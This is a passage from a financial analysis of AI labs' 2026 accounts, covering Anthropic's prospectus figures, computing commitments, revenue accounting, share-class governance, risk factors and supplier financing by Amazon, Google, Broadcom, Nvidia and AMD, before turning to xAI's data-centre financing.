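Anthropic looks like an excellent software company by gross margin, but that measure leaves out the cost of most of its computing, which goes into developing models. Kahn puts the computing and infrastructure used for research and development at $9.7 billion for the half-year. That can't be right as described, because *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development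 budget, including researchers' pay. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was for computing, then about $6.5 billion of computing went to everything else, mainly experiments and training. Subtracting all $8.95 billion from revenue leaves a margin of 45%.

Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, but dividing the half-year's revenue by the sum of $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion gives only about $1.35. The company's ratio is higher because it leaves out researchers' pay and holds only for the second quarter. In that quarter, revenue was $11.6 billion and all computing, for research as well as for customers, cost $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. For the first half as a whole, revenue was 1.8 times computing costs.

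The next table shows the ratio through 2026. The computing costs for the first and third quarters are estimates, calculated from the half-year total and growth rates in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
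| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.10 | $1.70 |
| Margin after all computing | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic's computing costs have still fallen sharply relative to revenue over the longer term. It spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter reversed part of that gain, because revenue grew 47% while computing costs grew 77%.

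Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with its own shares. The donation charge used no cash and may not recur on that scale. The computing expense is harder to dismiss, since it was about half of all the computing Anthropic paid for that quarter. Anthropic probably underestimated how much computing it would need, since it paid a premium for chips at short notice. That suggests demand was strong, but the accounts don't show whether the extra chips served customers or trained models.

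### Operating result, net loss and cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of the net loss to convertible notes (loans that later turn into shares) and similar contracts. Anthropic recorded this charge because the shares it owed these investors had risen in value. As at OpenAI in 2025, the charge used no cash.

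The charge matters to earlier shareholders because it measures how much of the company's rise in value went to the noteholders. It has almost no bearing on whether selling access to Claude is profitable, and it stops once the notes become shares.

Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million. A year earlier they had used $1.5 billion. Share-based pay of $2.2 billion and interest on Anthropic's large reserves explain part of the difference between the loss and the cash. Anthropic said the improvement also came partly from when customers paid it and when it paid its suppliers. That effect can reverse in the next half-year.

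By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from this that the company has spent very little money. That is true so far, given that OpenAI expects to burn nearly five times the $9.4 billion difference in 2026 alone. But Anthropic received $110.8 billion of its financing in the first half of 2026, so it has had little time to spend it, and its largest bills are still to come.

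Profit will also be harder to interpret. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through the chip company Broadcom. The cost of this equipment is spread over time, which Strauss and O'Reilly compare to the way an oil company accounts for a new well. Under some leases, part of each payment counts as debt repayment and does not appear in operating cash flow. An investor who follows only operating cash flow could miss much of what Anthropic spends on computing.

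### The case for judging each model separately

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that a lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Each year the lab sells the model it trained the year before and pays to train the next one. If the next one costs several times as much, the company reports a loss, even though the earlier model earned more than it cost.

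In the following invented example, each model costs four times as much to train as the one before, until the lab stops increasing its training budget in the fourth year. Each model goes on sale the year after its training and earns gross profit of twice its training cost before a new model replaces it.

| Year | Gross profit from the model on sale | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
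|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

The pattern can be written as a formula. If each model earns *m* times its cost and the next model costs *g* times as much as the last, then:

**company's result = cost of the last model × (*m* − *g*)**

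The company loses money whenever *g*, the growth in training costs, is larger than *m*, however profitable each model is, and makes money once *g* falls below *m*. An investor who accepts the argument will see the losses in the first three years as a sign that the lab is reinvesting in models that double its money.

The argument depends heavily on how long a model keeps selling. Suppose the first model starts out earning gross profit at a rate of $2 billion a year, but customers gradually leave for newer models. If that rate halves every six months, the model will earn $1.44 billion over its life (2 × 0.5 ÷ ln 2). If it halves every three months, the model will earn $0.72 billion and never recover the $1 billion it cost.

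Whether a model is profitable also depends on which costs are counted. Besides the final training run, a lab pays for many failed experiments and for the researchers who run them. If these add two dollars for every dollar spent on the final run, the first model's full cost is $3 billion, which is more than its gross profit of $2 billion. A lab's claim that a model paid for itself therefore means little unless the lab also says whether it counted only the final run.

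Finally, the newest model is always the most expensive, and nobody knows how well it will sell. By the end of the third year, the lab in the example has spent $21 billion on training and earned $10 billion. The first two models earned twice what they cost, but the third has to earn at least $11 billion for the lab to break even on all three. Venture funds are used to losing one stake out of many, but a lab can lose more on one late model than all its earlier successes earned.

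Anthropic doesn't publish revenue or costs for individual models, so outsiders can only test the argument on the whole company. The first half of 2026 looks like the fourth year in the table. Gross profit was about $13.9 billion. If the $9.7 billion is the full research and development budget, sales of existing models paid for all the work on new ones and left $4.2 billion. Sales, marketing, partnerships and administration cost about $4.9 billion, which resulted in a small operating loss. In 2025, by comparison, OpenAI's gross profit of $5.6 billion covered less than a third of its research and development.

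The return on earlier research also looks high. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent roughly $1.3 billion on computing that did not serve customers. In the first half of 2026, its gross profit was more than ten times that amount. This comparison overstates the return because it leaves out researchers' pay and all research spending in the second half of 2025, which probably produced much of what Anthropic sold in 2026. Even with those costs added, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic's models from that period lost money.

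The third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' for a time. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, one of its main models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Others blamed lower use in summer. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, so customers did not leave in large numbers. But if a rival's release can slow growth that much within a quarter, a model's most profitable period may be short.

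A lab also can't easily stop raising its research budget, as the imaginary lab does in its fourth year. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to do much of the work of building better AI. If that is right, competitors largely determine how fast Anthropic's training costs grow. The profit it would make by keeping its research budget flat is then mostly theoretical, because its sales would probably fall soon afterwards.

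### Commitments of up to twenty years, customers who can leave

Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline, which starts paying for its aircraft when they arrive, whether or not it can fill the seats. The contracts run for one to twenty years. Press reports have put their total value at $475 billion to almost $900 billion, because they counted different things at different dates.

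| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases from cloud companies, October filing (Kahn) |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 (Forlini) |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips (Kahn) |
| About $800 billion | Commitments added up by partner, October filing (Parekh) |
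| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September, November amendment (Rijo) |

Even the highest figure leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including them would bring the total above $1 trillion. But Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. About $213.8 billion relates to contracts that either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met, according to the investment firm AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Without those contracts, the highest figure falls to about $682 billion.

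Snowflake's commitment to spend $1.2 billion on cloud services was about two and a half times its annualised revenue when it listed. Anthropic's commitment of $895.4 billion is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Part of that difference comes from the length of the contracts, so the payments due soon are more useful to an investor. AdValorem puts those at $69.8 billion for the twelve months from the end of September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over those months, slightly less than the payments even before salaries are counted.

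Anthropic can afford a year like that. The listing raised $79.4 billion from new shares before bankers' fees, on top of the $131.7 billion the company held in June. Later years would be harder. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion for computing falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. To bring in two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing, as it did in its best quarter, Anthropic would need to average about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. That is a modest increase for a company that has grown more than tenfold in a year, but Anthropic has never had to plan so far ahead, and it would have to reach that level while OpenAI is cutting prices.

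Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn explains. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than 80 times that amount.

Price cuts could hurt Anthropic as quickly as losing customers. In the second quarter, its only profitable quarter so far, cutting prices by 8.4% would have eliminated the operating profit if usage had stayed the same. OpenAI can now see how much Anthropic earns on each dollar of sales, and Parekh expects it to set its own prices accordingly. Lower prices might attract more customers, but serving them would require more chips, which Anthropic was already renting at a premium.

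According to Franzen, Anthropic warns that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on other agreements and threaten its access to computing. Its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop competing AI products, and they might keep chips for themselves in a shortage.

Anthropic answers that it has more often had too little computing than too much. It has asked cloud companies for more than they were willing to supply, and it says its ability to build and sell models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities" of specialised computing. Ordering too little also costs money, as the $5.0 billion of short-term computing showed. If demand for computing stays this strong, Anthropic could probably use spare chips for research or find another company willing to take them. This defence is weakest in a general downturn, when other labs would also have spare chips.

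The company is also trying to get firmer commitments from customers by offering businesses lower prices per token if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such contracts resemble the annual subscriptions that made software revenue predictable, though $10.8 billion is still a small start. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between several kinds of chip from different suppliers, which should help it use whatever capacity it has. Under a new programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment from partners that find the sites and power and run the data centres. A series of deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, gives it access to more chips but adds another large commitment.

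Investors can't yet judge how well this balance is working. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, point out that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it processes, what it earns and spends on each, or how much of its contracted computing capacity has been delivered and is in use. These figures are the closest equivalent to the share of seats an airline fills, which its investors would expect to know. Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require them, just as regulators already require oil companies to report output and production costs.

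### Sales through cloud marketplaces

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own cloud customers and keep part of what those customers pay. How a lab counts these sales can change its revenue by billions of dollars without changing its profit.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross counting, or $80 of revenue under net counting, and has $80 either way. Accounting rules generally require a company to use gross counting if it controls the service until the customer receives it, and net counting if it only supplies or arranges a sale for somebody else. Two labs with slightly different contracts can therefore report similar sales differently while both follow the rules.

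Anthropic counts these sales gross, including the share the cloud companies keep. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned before the accounts came out that this made Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with that of most listed software companies. If we assume the cloud companies keep 20%, counting the sales net would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, or around $2.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

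The choice can also affect the gross margin. Anthropic's filing has a cost category for sales, marketing and partnerships, which came to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026 and probably includes the cloud companies' share. If so, that share was not subtracted in calculating the 85% margin. Subtracting the whole category would reduce the margin to 66%, but much of the money must have gone on ordinary sales and advertising, so the margin after partners' fees is somewhere between 66% and 85%. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing what it pays each partner.

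OpenAI's annualised revenue fell from a reported $70 billion in September 2026 to $50 billion in October because the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while the lower one counted only OpenAI's share. If that explains the whole gap, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's models. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is priced at 18 times its annualised revenue under the first method and 25 times under the second.

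Investors therefore have to put the two labs' revenue figures on the same basis before comparing them. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. Counting Anthropic's revenue net would close that gap only if the cloud companies kept nearly everything that customers pay for Claude on their marketplaces, which is very unlikely. Anthropic was clearly ahead, but by less than in the reported figures.

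Annualised revenue needs the same care. Futurum Group lists Anthropic's own figures as $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. The company's actual revenue for the quarter ending in March was $4.73 billion. None of these figures is false, but an investor who treated April's run rate as a year's sales would have been paying for growth that had not happened yet.

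### Who controls the company

Buying shares in Anthropic gives investors very little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no right to the company's profits or value.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others | One per share | Yes |
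| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose four of its seven directors. The founders' single Class F share gives them more votes than all other shareholders combined on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google own large stakes, but mostly in non-voting shares.

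Anthropic, like OpenAI since its restructuring, is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors could delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and investors would have no vote to overrule them. The lead investor in an ordinary venture round can at least argue against such a decision from a board seat. Anthropic's new shareholders can sell their shares, which OpenAI's investors could not easily do during the crisis of November 2023.

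The trust may be weaker in practice than its formal powers suggest. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. After that, the trust would have the larger role. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is good for corporate governance but was not designed to oversee AI safety. The founders' judgement therefore matters more to investors than the trust's, at least for the next several years.

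### Safety and regulatory risks

A company going public must list in its prospectus everything that might seriously harm its business, and lawyers usually make the list long. Anthropic's list takes up 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Many of the warnings would apply to any technology company, but some are about damage Claude might cause.

Anthropic wants to deploy millions of AI agents that work on their own for weeks at a time. According to Franzen, the company says it is unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the business using it, and whether courts would uphold the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts. People assigned to check the agents' work may not be able to keep up. In some agreements with outside firms that test its models, Anthropic has accepted unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company also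 warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

A software company's worst mistakes usually lead to lost customers, refunds and perhaps a fine. For an AI lab, a single accident could in principle cost more than the whole company is worth. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so people harmed in such an accident might go uncompensated. Nobody has a good way to put a price on this risk, and the accounts contain no estimate of it.

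In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic about privacy, data protection, and the safety and security of its products. The demand does not mean that the company broke any law.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its prospectus. The prospectus only briefly mentions that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and it treats the problem of making models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary business risk. It also presents slowing frontier AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together. Mowshowitz suspects that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors while still claiming a large mission. Investors who took the prospectus at face value might then be surprised if Anthropic later gave up a lot of revenue for safety.

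The November amendment added a warning about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which could trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo. If those rules delayed a new model, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing it had ordered, and customers could switch to a rival that had not waited.

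## Chip makers and cloud companies as investors

Several of the companies Anthropic will pay for computing are also its shareholders. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of it, and both sell it cloud services. In deals like these, a supplier buys shares in a lab, and the lab spends some or all of the money on the supplier's chips or data centres. Critics call this circular financing. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was an early example, since much of it came as credit for Microsoft's cloud.

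Rounds with a corporate investor now make up 87.9% of the value of American venture deals in AI, according to a July 2026 PitchBook note cited in Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026). PitchBook counts the whole value of any round that a corporation joined, so corporations supplied a smaller share of the money than this. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 counts in full, although Google's $10 billion and Amazon's $5 billion made up only 23% of it. In OpenAI's $122 billion round, Amazon and Nvidia supplied 66%. These two labs took 43% of the world's venture money in the first half of 2026, so a few very large rounds largely determine the 87.9% figure.

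### Why a supplier can pay more than a venture fund

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for 2% of a lab, at a post-money valuation of $500 billion, and the lab spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's gross margin is 75%, close to the 74.8% that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026, so the products cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker has paid out $12.5 billion and received $10 billion, so it owns 2% of the lab for a net cash outlay of $2.5 billion before tax.

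If the lab is really worth only $300 billion, the 2% stake is worth $6 billion. A venture fund would lose $4 billion by paying $10 billion for it, so it should refuse. The chip maker would gain $3.5 billion, and it would break even if the lab were worth $125 billion.

This only works if the lab would not have bought the chips anyway. If it would have, or if the chip maker could have sold them to somebody else, the investment produced no extra profit and the shares really cost $10 billion. In general:

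**real cost of the shares = investment × (1 − *s* × *m*)**

where *s* is the part of the investment that comes back as sales the supplier would not otherwise have made, and *m* is the gross margin on those sales.

| Part of the $10 billion that becomes extra sales | Real cost of the shares | Result if the shares are worth $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2.5 billion | +$3.5 billion |
| Half | $6.25 billion | −$0.25 billion |
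| None | $10 billion | −$4 billion |

When chips are scarce, a supplier can usually find another buyer, so the correct row is probably nearer the bottom of the table than critics assume. The supplier may still want to keep a large customer from moving to a rival's chips, and that benefit is hard to put into a formula.

The deal also adds more to the chip maker's reported profit than to its cash. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit as soon as it delivers the chips. It records the shares as an asset, so their cost doesn't reduce profit unless they later lose value.

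### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when the two companies made a larger deal in April 2026. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, including on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon invested another $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. By July, $15.0 billion of that offer remained, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The $5 billion difference matches Amazon's investment in the May round, which would bring its total to about $18 billion.

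At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $289 billion, or 16 times what Amazon seems to have invested. The stake includes convertible notes with a principal of $6.2 billion, which turn into shares at about $3.37 each, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The notes alone were worth $152.8 billion at the listing price, though a cap on Amazon's ownership kept most of them from converting straight away. Amazon made this gain by buying early at a low price, and would have made it without selling Anthropic any computing.

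Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic in the same month. It paid $10 billion immediately, at a $350 billion valuation, and can make the other $30 billion depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contract. That April, Anthropic also agreed to buy several gigawatts of capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Data-centre builders measure capacity in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run.

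Amazon's and Google's deals both release money in stages, as venture rounds do, but the amounts and conditions were agreed in advance. Google didn't overpay, since investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May.

### Broadcom's offer to finance the rent

Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Anthropic will pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years under one equipment lease. Rijo describes a March 2026 contract that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. Anthropic can use the notes only for rent on the equipment, so it can't use them to borrow from Broadcom for salaries or another supplier's chips.

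The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes during a "breach period" as defined in the contract. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes at 9% and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The rate is high for a company with more than $100 billion in cash, so Anthropic may use the notes only if other money runs short, which would mean Broadcom was lending more as Anthropic became a riskier borrower.

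Broadcom also supports a separate $34.5 billion loan. According to the research group Epoch AI, a company set up for the purpose borrows from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, from its rival Blackstone and from banks. It buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt, which lowers the interest rate. According to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Broadcom's guarantee has a limit of $29 billion. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has far more money.

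### Nvidia and AMD with OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan never became a contract. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies had still not signed one, and OpenAI was buying Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). The companies soon replaced the plan with an ordinary $30 billion share purchase, as eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported.

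When OpenAI announced the round in February, it described Nvidia's $30 billion as already invested, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*. Nvidia probably paid it more slowly. It added a net $17.9 billion to its stakes in all private companies in the three months to late April, and another $13.1 billion in the next three months. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of this went to OpenAI.

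Nvidia has since promised OpenAI much more in guarantees than in cash. It first planned to guarantee $250 billion, then cut the figure to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). In August it signed guarantees of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's leases at a site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI could eventually get about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

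Nvidia set out the terms in its next quarterly report. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover certain parts of the rent and power payments on 20-year leases. Each guarantee takes effect only when its phase of the site opens, and all of them end if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. An ordinary guarantor would charge OpenAI a fee for taking this risk, but Nvidia instead gets a site that will use only its AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

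AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD rather than investing in OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD granted it warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At that price the full set would be worth $96 billion.

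The warrants work like a discount because OpenAI pays cash for the chips and gets some of the value back through the dilution of AMD's other shareholders. Accounting rules require AMD to subtract the value of the warrants from its revenue, so the cost of winning the customer appears in its accounts. Nvidia doesn't have to make a similar subtraction for its $30 billion investment.

### The $26 billion beside Anthropic's listing

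When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven suppliers bought another 313 million shares at the public price of $83, paying $26.0 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). This was 22% of the new money Anthropic raised. Cape Fear Advisors lists what each company paid.

| Buyer | Paid | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud services and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | AI chips |
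| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased equipment and loans to pay for it |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud services, at least $47.2 billion of them by mid-2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufacturing of chips that other companies design |

The suppliers had already promised Anthropic most of this money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that after Google's purchase, Anthropic could ask Google for another $10 billion, down from $20 billion. AMD had agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic installed its chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts towards that. Nvidia had said in 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors thinks its purchase fulfilled that promise. If so, at most $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was new. Anthropic still benefited because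 it got the money immediately instead of having to meet the suppliers' conditions first.

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the suppliers bought non-voting Class N shares, which generally become voting shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. The suppliers did not agree to a lock-up, the usual commitment not to sell for some months after a listing, but securities law limits how soon they can resell.

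### The case against these deals, and the replies

Critics say that a supplier that funds its customers is partly buying its own sales. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares the $58.1 billion with the $4.95 billion Nvidia spent on shares in the same months of 2025. Nvidia's spending on shares grew from 3% of its revenue to 20%. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, it would have accounted for only a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Kress told analysts that Nvidia also invests in its suppliers to help them build faster, so some of the $58.1 billion probably went to companies that buy few of its chips.

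The usual reply is that customers really want the computing. Anthropic's accounts support this, since its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 1.8 times its computing costs. The reply is weaker for OpenAI, which paid Microsoft more in 2025 than it earned from all its customers. Investors had to cover the difference, and in 2026 OpenAI's suppliers became its largest investors.

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies will lose value. Its guarantees, which totalled $118 billion in October, would add to its losses, because it has to pay when a customer can't. Gains on shares already made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the first half of its financial year.

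Defenders answer that supplier investment spreads risk. A lab that sells shares doesn't have to repay investors in a bad year, and Nvidia or Google can survive a loss that would ruin a venture fund. But nearly all the companies sharing this risk depend on demand for AI, so a fall in demand would probably hurt them at the same time. Broadcom doesn't support $4.5 billion of Anthropic's chip loan, which Epoch AI sees as a sign that outside lenders will take the risk themselves. This is real evidence, but the unsupported portion is only 13% of the loan.

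Supplier money also makes valuations harder to trust. The chip maker in the example could pay $500 billion for a lab worth $300 billion and still make money overall, while a venture fund in the same round pays the same price without any profit on the chips. Since Amazon and Nvidia supplied two thirds of OpenAI's March round, the $852 billion valuation is weak evidence of what a purely financial investor would have paid. Anthropic's price has been better tested, because its suppliers committed fixed sums at whatever price the public offering set, and other investors bought $93.5 billion of shares at that price. The shares closed at $88.91 two days after pricing.

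Competition is another worry, since Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's rivals. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could leave other developers short of computing, make it harder for labs to change supplier and give cloud companies access to sensitive information. The year before, Britain's competition regulator had decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's stake in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as control over when financing becomes available, but finds no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Buying from so many suppliers should also make Anthropic less dependent on any one. The clearest harm to competition so far is probably at the Ohio site, where AMD has little chance of selling anything for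 20 years.

### Lucent and the telecoms crash

Suppliers financed their customers long before AI. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 so people could buy its cars on credit. The practice went badly wrong around 2000, when telecoms equipment makers lent to new phone and internet companies that had few paying users.

Lucent, the largest American telecom equipment maker, promised customers as much as $8.1 billion in financing, equal to about 24% of its $33.8 billion revenue in the 2000 financial year. It agreed to lend one of them, Winstar, up to $2 billion to build a wireless network, largely with Lucent's equipment. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt. Many of Lucent's other customers cut their orders or failed, and by 2002 its revenue had fallen to $12.3 billion.

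Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to its revenue as Lucent's promises to its customers were. They equal 25% of Nvidia's annualized revenue, based on its latest quarter, not counting the shares it has bought. But Nvidia can afford much bigger losses. Its net profit in that quarter was $65.3 billion, more than half the value of its guarantees, whereas Lucent had promised its customers almost seven times the $1.2 billion it earned in a whole year.

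Broadcom looks more like Lucent. Its notes and its guarantee for Anthropic could total $71 billion, more than its revenue of about $64 billion in the 2025 financial year, although its sales have grown quickly since. Anthropic is a far stronger customer than Winstar was, but AI chips are worse security for a lender than fibre-optic cable. Cable from 2000 was still useful twenty years later, and the companies that bought it cheaply from bankrupt owners did well. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and few other labs would want them if Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed.

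## xAI: debt, owned data centres and a merger into SpaceX

By early 2026 xAI, like Anthropic, was leasing some of its chips from a company created to borrow against them. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it makes the Grok chatbot. It had sold shares and borrowed at 12.5% interest to build its own data centres, while most rivals rented theirs from cloud companies. It then merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, and its investors became SpaceX shareholders.

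### Building Colossus

xAI put its first large data centre, Colossus, in an existing factory building in Memphis, Tennessee. The prospectus for SpaceX's listing, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says the first group of chips was running there after 122 days. At a second site, Colossus II, it took 91 days. The prospectus compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison flatters xAI somewhat, because the first building already stood and the count stops at the first group of chips, but xAI clearly built fast. The two sites had about 1.0 gigawatt of computing in the June 2026 prospectus. SpaceX's results for the quarter ending that month gave 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

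SpaceX's AI division, which consists of xAI and the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025, four times its revenue. By comparison, Zoom's capital spending was 9% of its revenue in the year before it listed. The AI division spent another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

xAI sold $6 billion of shares in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In mid-2025 it raised about $5 billion from shares and $5 billion from debt, including the notes at 12.5%. It sold another $20 billion of shares in January 2026, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion.

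Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills* (2025) reported, however, that xAI would at first not own the Nvidia chips planned for its Colossus II data centre or control the gas plant that powered it. Valor Equity Partners, a long-time backer of Musk's companies, was raising $20 billion for a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that would buy the chips and lease them to xAI.

### How the chip-leasing vehicle works

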